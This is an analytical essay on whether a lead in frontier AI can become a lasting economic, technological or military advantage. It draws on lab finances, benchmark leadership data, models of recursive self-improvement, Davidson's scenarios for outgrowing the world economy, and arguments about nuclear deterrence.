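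SpaceX is an awkward example because its share price also reflects its rockets and satellites. It was a rocket company that took over an AI lab, the reverse of the slogan's prediction, although Musk controlled both. Anthropic may be a cleaner test. It raised $81.3bn in its share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, and its shares now trade on the stock market, so it could make similar purchases. Its largest commitments so far are for computing power.

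### Advertising

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called advertising a last resort. By August it expected advertising revenue to reach $1bn a year, and by early December the reported annual rate was $3bn, about 6% of its total annualised revenue. Google and Meta each earn many times as much from advertising.

OpenAI has entered advertising, and quickly, but superior intelligence explains only part of it. Advertisers pay OpenAI because so many people use ChatGPT. A rival with a slightly better model but few users could not sell the same advertisements. OpenAI's lead in AI helped it in advertising because it first produced a lead in users, a complementary asset that most labs lack.

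### Who is keeping the gains

The labs have been cutting their prices. OpenAI reduced its prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September. Morningstar, an investment research company, found that the price of processing text with AI had fallen by 97% since the end of 2024. When prices fall this much, much of the benefit goes to the companies that use AI or their customers.

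On Vercel, a platform for software developers, cheap open-weight models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but nearly two-thirds of the spending still went to Anthropic. Developers seem to send routine work to cheap models and pay much more for tasks where quality matters. Vercel's users can switch models unusually easily, so a hospital or a bank might be slower to move to a cheaper one.

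The labs' revenue also doesn't cover their costs. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9bn in the third quarter, more than its revenue, according to the Wall Street Journal's figures in Gulf News. Anthropic came much closer to breaking even, with an operating loss of $567m. Part of what customers pay the labs goes to the companies that supply their computing power.

Some of those suppliers are also competitors. Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for computing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes its warning to investors that the major cloud companies have their own AI models. They could favour these models in price, placement or access to scarce computing capacity. Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic and resell its models. Anthropic therefore has the same problem with its suppliers as a bank that worries about depending on Anthropic.

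### Keeping the best model private

Withholding its newest model from customers would be very expensive for Anthropic, because more than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. OpenAI refused to supply Astra to one customer, Cursor, but still planned to release the model to others.

Secrecy makes more sense for a model used in AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry, writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his close reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic's core business plan is to have its AI help build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

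## Does a lead in AI last long enough to be used?

Anthropic plans to have its AI help build better AI, betting that a small lead will grow. So far, rivals have caught up with each leading model within months, but turning a lead into new drugs or factories may take years. People who expect lasting leads argue that the past is a poor guide because AI will soon do the research that people do now.

### Why a lead might grow

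The case for a growing lead rests on recursive self-improvement, since the company with the best AI would also have the best AI researchers. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei raised the possibility that a "temporary lead" held by the United States and its allies "could be parlayed into a durable advantage" in this way. Aschenbrenner had gone further in *Situational Awareness*, writing that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" (quoted in Amadori et al.), because AI might go from roughly human-level to far above it in that time. He thought this plausible if there was a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI research done by AI makes capabilities rise very quickly.

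An example shows the difference between the two claims. Suppose AI capability doubles every four months for everyone and the leader is four months ahead. The leader's AI is then always twice as capable as the follower's. Now suppose AI researchers cut the leader's doubling time to two months. After a year, the leader has doubled six times and the follower three times, so the leader's AI is now 16 times as capable as the follower's.

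But the follower may get the same speed-up four months later, once its AI is as good as the leader's was. In that case, the advantage grows only to 4.

| What happens | Leader's advantage at the start | Advantage after a year | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both keep doubling every four months | 2 times | 2 times | 4 months |
| The leader alone speeds up to two months | 2 times | 16 times | 16 months |
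| The follower also speeds up, four months later | 2 times | 4 times | 4 months |

When both companies double at the same rate, the leader's advantage is 2 to the power of (months behind ÷ doubling time in months). If both doubled every month, a four-month lag would mean a 16-fold advantage. Faster progress can therefore make the same lag matter more. This is enough for Aschenbrenner's claim, but Amodei's "durable advantage" also requires the leader to stop the follower from speeding up in the same way, or to use the extra months to gain something that lasts.

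It is hard to say what "16 times as capable" would mean in practice. Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that chess programs have improved at a steady rate on the usual rating scale, but that the same improvement is exponential when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A 16-fold advantage on some scale might let a company run a drug programme no rival could match, or it might mean a slightly higher test score.

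### How long leads have lasted

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked first on it for about a year after its release in March 2023. Another model overtook it in February 2024, and by early July 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest stay since GPT-4, at just over three months.

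These figures are for individual models, and a company can stay ahead by replacing its own model with a better one. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, OpenAI led for more than six months, first with o1-mini in September 2024 and then with o1 in December, until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead at the end of March 2025. Google led for 16 days, until OpenAI released o3.

Many of the margins are also tiny. Between February and April 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model that scored between 156.1 and 156.7, with uncertainty ranges more than ten points wide. The index can't reliably rank these models, and it is better evidence that the companies were close together than that any one of them was ahead.

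Anthropic predicted in its 2023 pitch deck that nobody would catch the makers of the best 2025 and 2026 models "in subsequent cycles". Those cycles have barely begun, so the forecast could still come true, but it depended on someone being far ahead by now. Instead, Meta released a model in April 2026 that scored less than three points below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, then a month old.

It also looks doubtful that a leading group will pull away from everyone else, which is perhaps what the deck meant, since it refers to "companies". Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. It compares 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so four months may be a low estimate. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out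 in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, which Google had passed five months earlier.

The economist Brad DeLong argues in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that if the top model's lead over other models has shrunk from 26% to 6%, this is no longer a winner-take-all market. He may be right about the market, but the percentages are weak evidence for it because, as with chess ratings, a small percentage difference in score can reflect a large difference in ability. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is only about 5% of the newer model's score, and OpenAI took most of a year to make that improvement.

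The lead has been much more stable between countries than between companies. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The United States could therefore keep its lead even when an American company lost its own in seven weeks.

Whether seven weeks or seven months is long enough depends on what the leader wants to do. Either is plenty of time to profit from better trading or win software customers, but far too short for most clinical trials. A leader with so little time would do better to use its model to gain something that lasts longer, such as users or computing power. For example, OpenAI doesn't lose its users whenever Google pulls ahead for a month.

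### How followers catch up

Falling training costs help every company behind the leader. Amodei guessed in 2025 that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about fourfold each year. If so, a company with equally good methods and a quarter of the leader's budget would be about a year behind; with a tenth of the budget, it would be about 20 months behind.

Some followers have done much better than that. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored less than two points lower. It may be worse at real work than its score suggests. An earlier model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, came close to American models on some tasks, but Amodei thought Claude was still much better at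 practical programming.

Followers can also learn from the leader's experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models. Most of the rest went to experiments. A company that knows which ideas worked can skip many of the ones that failed.

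That knowledge gets out in several ways:

- A product can reveal that an idea works. OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to reason step by step before it answers, in September 2024. By January 2025 DeepSeek had a model, R1, that Amodei said "essentially replicates" o1.
- Companies publish some of their methods. Amodei expected American labs to adopt DeepSeek's ways of making training cheaper, if they had not already found them, so the leader can learn from the follower too.
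- Researchers change jobs. They know which experiments failed as well as which succeeded, and failures seldom appear in papers.
- A follower can train its model on the leader's answers, a practice known as distillation, as Musk admitted xAI had done with OpenAI's models.
- Someone can steal the parameters. The thief gets the whole model at once, but still needs computers to run it and the skill to build the next one.

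Labs try to block some of these routes. Amodei discussed defences against distillation and espionage in an interview with ChinaTalk, for example.

Most of these routes depend on people, who take months to move to another lab or to write up a result and try it out elsewhere. If AIs did the research and made a year's worth of discoveries in a month, a follower might learn about each one only after it was out of date. Fewer employees would understand the discoveries, too, so rivals would have fewer people to hire. How easily followers catch up today is therefore only limited evidence about what would happen after AI took over the research.

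### What holds followers back

The biggest obstacle to overtaking the leader is computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and hardware worth about $7bn. The cost of the leading machine had been almost doubling every year. If that continued, the cost would reach $200bn in 2030, which very few companies could afford. A follower with a smaller machine can reach last year's level but can't easily take the lead.

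The United States had about 75% of the computing power in one dataset of AI supercomputers, and China had about 15%. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing, and companies can rent machines in other countries, so these shares are only a rough guide to who can train which models.

The American government has tried to preserve this advantage with export controls, which since 2022 have restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Some people concluded from DeepSeek's success that the controls had failed, but Amodei argued that they mattered more than ever. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, worth around $1bn. The controls did not yet cover some of these, others had probably reached China before a ban, and some had very likely been smuggled. But he thought that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips, and argued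 that a $100bn trade, unlike a $1bn one, would be impossible to hide.

Amodei runs a company that competes with DeepSeek, although he denied that the controls were a way to avoid competition. One prediction in the same essay looks wrong so far. He wrote that several companies could make good reasoning models only because the technique was new and still cheap, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true". Fifteen months later, three Chinese companies, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, had models that scored about as high as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Export controls may still have held the Chinese companies back, and Amodei expected the controls to matter most when training required far more chips than it did in 2025.

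Secrecy also slows followers and makes leads harder to measure. Epoch AI can only score models that it or someone else has tested. Its table lists an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind without a score. A lab that used a new model internally for six months before selling it would be further ahead than the index suggested, though it would give up six months of sales.

### Has AI started to speed up AI research?

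AI already does a lot of work inside the labs. According to Anthropic figures reported by Cunningham and colleagues, each of the company's engineers merged roughly eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared Claude's choices in AI research with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, tested in April 2026, did so 64% of the time. At OpenAI, the share of research computing used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months.

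Epoch AI looked at code contributions to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Contributors merged very high-effort work on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and on about 8% a year later.

More code does not necessarily mean faster progress. The top score on Epoch's index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. If better AI were greatly speeding up AI research, the line should bend upwards. But AI might still be helping, since progress could have slowed without it as easy ideas ran out.

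Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this feedback could keep speeding up on its own, even if a lab hired nobody and bought no more chips. More efficient training produces better AI, which does more research, which makes training more efficient. They show that each round is stronger than the last only if

return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of efficiency on AI capability > 1.

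The estimated return to research is about 1, because the efficiency of training and the effort spent on research have each roughly tripled per year, so 1% more effort has produced about 1% more efficiency. The effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5, which means that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on Epoch's index. The effect of capability on research productivity must therefore be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive.

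One estimate of the actual figure compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with the more recent Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early studies did not clearly show that AI made programmers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the 15% needed. Reaching 15% would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

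The fourfold figure is probably too high, because staff were judging their own productivity and because research also needs computing power, which faster programming does not supply. But 9% is an average over 16 points, and the latest points may have helped much more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger and do not rule out that it will soon pass the threshold.

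Their conclusion also depends on how fast training is becoming more efficient. They assume a threefold improvement each year, but one of the estimates they list is tenfold. Using the tenfold estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which puts the 9% estimate above it. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, as OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests, and that would push the threshold back up. By the best available calculation, AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but we can't be very confident in that result.

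Forecasts are similarly divided. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) how likely it was that a key measure of AI progress would start growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are about different events, since an AI could build its successor without making progress three times as fast.

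A leader also gains from the cycle Harris described, in which a better model brings in the money for the next one. Cunningham and colleagues consider this effect already obvious. But labs pay for much of their research with investors' money, and investors can back a company that is behind if they expect it to catch up.

### What an intelligence explosion would do to a lead

Cunningham and colleagues warn that an acceleration could turn small differences in technical skill into large differences in power. Ord also thinks AI-led research would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, because it would widen the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind. But his analysis suggests the gap would not keep widening forever.

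Much depends on what Ord calls the generation time, the time it takes to use one improvement in AI to produce the next. A company with a four-month lead is two rounds ahead if the generation time is two months, and about 17 rounds ahead if it is a week. In some mathematical models, AI capability rises to infinity by a fixed date, but Ord proves that this can't happen unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

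He doubts it will. AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so the gains would soon run out. Better training methods take months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. AI might shorten all of these times without eliminating them.

Ord therefore thinks an explosion could go through several phases. Progress speeds up as AI replaces human researchers, continues for a while at a new, faster rate, and finally levels off at some limit. Suppose a follower goes through the same phases four months after the leader. If the doubling time falls from four months to one, the leader's advantage grows from a factor of 2 to a factor of 16 and then stops growing. Once the leader reaches the limit, the follower starts to close the gap, and it catches up about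 four months later unless the leader has used its advantage to stop it.

The advantage might also be limited to certain kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is likely to speed up first in areas where a computer can easily check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, before it does so in messier work. A lab could then be far ahead in designing training methods and still have little to offer a hospital or a car maker.

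Companies might also reach different limits. Ord lists several possible causes of a lower limit, including poor training data, a kind of neural network that can't go any further, and flaws in the AI that started the process. A leader that began with the wrong design could get stuck, and a slower rival could overtake it.

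## Could one country or company outgrow the rest of the world?

A lead in AI that lasted only months could still matter if the leader used it to build an economy that nobody could catch up with. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. He asks whether the leading country could gain a decisive strategic advantage peacefully, by growing until it produced almost all of the world's output. He sets aside the chance that rivals would use force to stop it, and he describes his conclusions as "lightly held".

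### Why a larger economy might pull away

When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one. If both grow by 3% a year, the American economy will still be about eight times as large in a century.

Davidson thinks that AGI, together with capable robots, could make growth superexponential, which means that the growth rate itself keeps rising. A company today can spend its profits on more machines, but it can't manufacture people to run them. If AI and robots did all the work, an economy could turn output into more workers, who would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. He illustrates the effect with a simple equation:

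Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is the number of years elapsed, and k sets the speed of growth. The equation implies that an economy's growth rate is k times its current size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose k is 0.03 and two economies start at sizes 1.2 and 1.0.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
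| 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 55% |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 57% |
| 20 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 63% |
| 25 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 75% |
| 27 | 42.9 | 5.3 | 89% |

The larger economy grows at 3.6% a year at the start and the smaller one at 3%. By year 25 the rates are 36% and 12%. Yet the smaller economy always takes about five and a half years to reach the larger one's current size. As with AI models, a fixed lag gives the leader a bigger advantage when both sides speed up.

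This equation couldn't hold for long, because the larger economy would become infinite shortly before year 28. But MacAskill and Moorhouse get a similar result in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* from a formula that never reaches infinity. In their example, the leader's economy goes from about 20 times the size of the follower's to about 150 times in one period.

Growth has accelerated before. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that world output was growing by about 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% by 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. One explanation is that new ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, people in the richest countries started having fewer children as they got richer. This broke the loop there, and output per person in those countries has grown at a roughly steady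 rate since. AI workers could restore the loop. Davidson concluded that growth above 30% a year was plausible this century but far from certain.

He estimates that economies would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with more than 99% of output. MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to think growth could be that fast. A robot can work about five times as many hours as a person, so one that did a $50,000-a-year job could earn its owner $250,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run, it would pay for itself in less than six months, and the owner could buy more robots. But the robots have to be good enough to do the job, and MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the general-purpose robots of 2025 to an extremely drunk person. The return would also fall as robots became common.

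### Why the leader needs more than half of world output

The equation treats each country as a separate economy, but countries that trade grow partly as one. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading while other countries kept trading with each other, the rest of the world would be the larger economy and would grow faster. Davidson therefore thinks a country, or a group of countries that trade with each other, must start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

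AI might let one country produce most of the world's output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. American output is now about a third of the rest of the world's combined. If that ratio rose eightfold, the United States would produce about 73% of the world's output. With the same eightfold rise, China would produce about two-thirds.

The United States could also form a bloc with its allies. By Davidson's rounded figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5% of world output, so losing any one of them would take the bloc below half.

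No country can make everything it needs. The most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a country without access to them would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A leader with 60% of world output would keep that share, and it could recover within weeks if growth were fast enough. It might not have to stop trading, because threatening to stop could get it better terms.

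The example depends on everyone losing the same share of their output. If the leader's output fell to a third and everyone else's only fell by half, the leader's share would drop from 60% to 50%, and its advantage would be gone. An economy that doubles every year would need about 19 months to make up a threefold loss, while one that grows by 3% a year would need 37 years. So a leader could cut itself off without a long setback only after growth had already become extremely fast, and by then other countries might have the technology too.

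### Stopping other countries from copying

The objection Davidson finds most persuasive is that other countries would copy the leader. The leader has to discover each new technology, while followers can buy, study or steal it. Copying helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States for parts of the 20th century. AI methods already spread quickly between labs, and physical products may be even harder to protect, because anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

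The leader's own companies would also want to spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company could earn a great deal by helping foreign firms use those factories and workers. Its AI might teach workers in a German factory to build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the German firm's business, the firm could keep most of the gain. Even if an American company owned the factory, the German government could tax it.

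To outgrow Germany, the American government would have to forbid such deals even though both sides profit from them. People in the buyer's country learn how the technology works from each sale, and the companies selling it have no reason to weigh that against the sale. The United States would be giving up income now for a larger share of world output later, and Chinese AI companies might take the customers it turned away.

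Davidson can imagine a government making this effort in two situations. A small group might seize power in the United States and use obedient AI to run the economy. Or the United States and its allies might extend their existing export controls on AI chips to try to outgrow authoritarian countries. He thinks the second is more likely.

American policy is currently mixed. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper, describes Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan and Qatar. This looks like the start of a trading bloc. But the paper also says that the Trump administration is seeking global dominance "through technology exports". Exports can earn money and make other countries depend on American suppliers, but they also spread the technology that Davidson's leader would have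 to hoard.

A commenter on Davidson's post thought foreign engineers, like followers in AI research, might finish copying a product only after it was obsolete. Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI to help them. They disagreed mainly about how good that AI would be. Davidson accepted that a follower whose AI was six months behind during an intelligence explosion might well be unable to catch up. He remains unsure whether copying would keep the leader's share of world output below 90%.

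### Why allies might refuse to join

A group that outgrew everyone else could later split in the same way. If 100 people each controlled 1% of the economy, 51 of them could trade only with each other and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone invited to join the first group might refuse, for fear of being left behind in a later split.

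Davidson doubts that this fear would always be enough. Democracies might unite against authoritarian countries and trust that no similar cause would later divide them. A single country has even less to worry about, because its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away. The first reason seems weaker to me, since allies who share an ideology still quarrel about trade.

### Taking resources in space

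A country could also grow by claiming resources that nobody uses yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that collected most of the rest would have far more energy than everyone else combined.

Expanding into space would not necessarily increase the leader's share of output. If the United States produced 60% of world output, it might build 60% of the solar collectors in space and still have 60%. Its share would rise only if the first to arrive could keep others out. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is possible, partly because latecomers would still have to launch everything from Earth while the first arrivals could build in space.

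Claiming resources in space could, however, make a temporary lead permanent. If a country reached 90% of world output because its technology was ahead, its share would fall once it ran out of things to invent and followers caught up. But if it had already claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, it would keep its advantage even when everyone had the same technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia, whose territory grew 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. Russia has kept much of that land through several political upheavals.

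### Could a single company do it?

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether one company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating AI research before its rivals and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would also need to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) before a rival caught up.

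The world has roughly $400 trillion of physical capital, far too much for any company to buy. Davidson generously supposes that a company acquires $1 trillion of it, about twelve times what Anthropic raised in its record share sale, and then has nine months left. If its robots and factories doubled every month, it would finish with $512 trillion. But he expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion. He later decided this was too pessimistic, because the company might have AI far beyond AGI by the time it started building. He still thinks a company is unlikely to succeed.

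One advantage a company has over a country is that it can decide as a single organisation which technologies to sell. A commenter argued that the company would keep its best AI and machines in-house, sell the second-best, and spend the income on raw materials and labour. Customers would have to accept this if every other company's AI was much worse.

Davidson answered that some suppliers would be able to refuse. ASML might demand a large share of the profits and, if the AI company said no, wait six months for a competitor to catch up. The commenter thought the company could get around ASML by hiring its staff or buying from its suppliers, but Davidson expected that to take many months. The company's chances therefore depend heavily on how long it can keep a monopoly, which no lab has today.

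### Why most economists expect much slower growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public about US economic growth. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% a year, slightly above official projections. Even if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. At that rate an economy doubles in 20 years, while Davidson's argument requires it to double in about two.

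Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. Experts disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Someone could therefore accept all of the labs' predictions about their models and still expect growth of 3.5%.

The economists pointed to slow adoption, shortages of infrastructure and the history of earlier general-purpose technologies. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technology that businesses had bought in the 1970s and 1980s. A factory that robots designed, built and staffed might avoid some of this delay because it would have no old routines to change.

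The answer also depends heavily on whether AI can do all human work or only most of it. The Council collected estimates of AI's effect on the size of the economy that range from about 1% to 45%, all of which assume that AI replaces people only partly. It contrasts them with economist Robin Hanson's model, in which machines can do every human task and the economy grows by 45% a year. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, that tenth could slow down the rest, much as clinical trials slow down drug development.

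In the summer of 2026, another panel of experts forecast growth in 2050 if AI progress was rapid. The median forecast was 5% a year for advanced economies and close to 6% for emerging ones, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. AI would raise growth more in rich countries, which have recently grown by about 2% a year, but their share of world output would still be shrinking. The experts gave advanced economies a one-in-ten chance of growing by at least 10% a year. Even at 10%, their output would take about seven years to double.

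These forecasts concern something that has never happened, and theory allows for faster growth than they suggest. Karger and colleagues cite models in which growth keeps accelerating if AI automates both production and research. They also cite two researchers who estimate about a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden break in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) summarises the possibility they raise that AGI's effects could be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and slow enough for societies to adapt. The internet made some American companies extremely rich, but the United States still produces only a quarter of the world's output.

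### What happened when Britain industrialised first

Britain's industrial revolution is the closest precedent for one country leading the world into much faster growth. The eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output that Davidson cites was from 1% to 8%. It took four centuries and began long before the steam engine. The precedent shows that a technological leader can greatly increase its share, but it gives little support to the idea that a country could go from a quarter of world output to three-quarters.

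Britain also tried to stop other countries from copying its technology. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, took his knowledge to the United States anyway in 1789. By the end of the 19th century the American economy was larger than Britain's. But the technology spread unevenly. Income per person in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's now. A leader in AI might likewise leave many countries far behind without outgrowing its main rivals.

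The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise much more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies than by inventing them first. Spreading them depends more on having many competent engineers than on having a few brilliant inventors. By this account, the United States overtook Britain by using machinery widely, while Germany did not achieve the same success with its lead in chemistry. A country whose factories and hospitals made good use of AI could therefore overtake the country with the best lab. If Harris is right that China concentrates on using AI in manufacturing and medicine, then under Ding's theory this may be a better strategy than racing to build the most capable model.

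AGI could weaken this argument by doing the engineers' work. British manufacturers could build more machines but still had to find people to run them, whereas Davidson imagines an economy that can also build robots to run them. Britain's experience is therefore a good guide only while much of the work still needs people.

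## Would the winner also gain military and political control?

A country that produced most of the world's goods would still need a way to make other countries obey it. People who expect total dominance think AI would provide this too, by producing weapons that no opponent could resist. A small group could also use AI to take over its own country.

### How an AI lead could win a war

Aschenbrenner makes the military case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to bring a century of military progress in less than ten years, and he uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition of about the same size destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000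 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided bombs, stealth aircraft and sensors.

If a century of progress happened every decade, a country would need to be two or three years ahead in AI to have a lead that large. The current American lead over China of about seven months would equal only about six years of ordinary progress, though Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be enough in a very fast intelligence explosion.

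The Gulf War is also an odd example of total victory. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait but did not go on to Baghdad, and Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another 12 years. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would defeat even a country that did, and he suggests several ways:

- Superhuman hacking could cripple much of an opponent's military.
- Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the vehicles that carry mobile missiles.
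- Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could cross the border unnoticed and sabotage nuclear weapons.
- Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.
- AI scientists could invent entirely new weapons, perhaps including a way to switch off nuclear weapons from a distance.

Rendall and colleagues cite *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, which raises similar fears about submarines, mobile launchers and missile defence.

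In his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) calls such a breakthrough a "wonder weapon". His example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim can't strike back with one of its own. He asks the senators what the government would do if a lab announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the best 1% of people.

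But Mitre, who works at the research organisation RAND, also described a slower route to power. He thinks armed forces gain more from adopting a technology well than from inventing it first, much as Ding argues about economic growth. For example, AI might change whether it is easier to hide forces or to find them, and the country that best reorganised its military in response would benefit.

### Why nuclear weapons might still deter a superintelligent opponent

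The political scientist James Fearon replies to the dominance claim in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that nuclear weapons changed war because they let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Even an opponent with better drones or a much larger economy would face that danger.

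The leader in AI could escape it only by destroying all of its opponent's nuclear weapons before they could be used or by stopping nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon thinks the opponent could prevent both, even without AGI of its own. If hacking improves, a country can disconnect its nuclear command systems from other networks. If submarines become easy to find at sea, Russia could keep some in Lake Baikal and the United States could keep some in Lake Superior. Decoys make the search harder, and missiles can change course at random. If missile defence becomes almost perfect, a country can smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities, as smugglers already do with drugs.

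An attacker would also have to get almost everything right the first time. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the chance per warhead is 99.9%, the chance of destroying all of them rises to 82%, which still leaves almost a one-in-five chance of nuclear retaliation.

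A weapon that disabled every warhead at once would avoid this problem. But the attacker could not rehearse the attack on the real arsenal, and Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the attack's chance of success.

Missile defence has to meet a similar standard. Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel with about 300 missiles and drones, of which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99%. That was an excellent result against conventional weapons, but it would have been a catastrophe if the three or so that got through had carried nuclear warheads.

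Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that can brainwash a country's leaders, though he notes that nuclear deterrence might then be a minor concern. He also doubts the value of trying to define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be likely even if it is hard to conceive of. They compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

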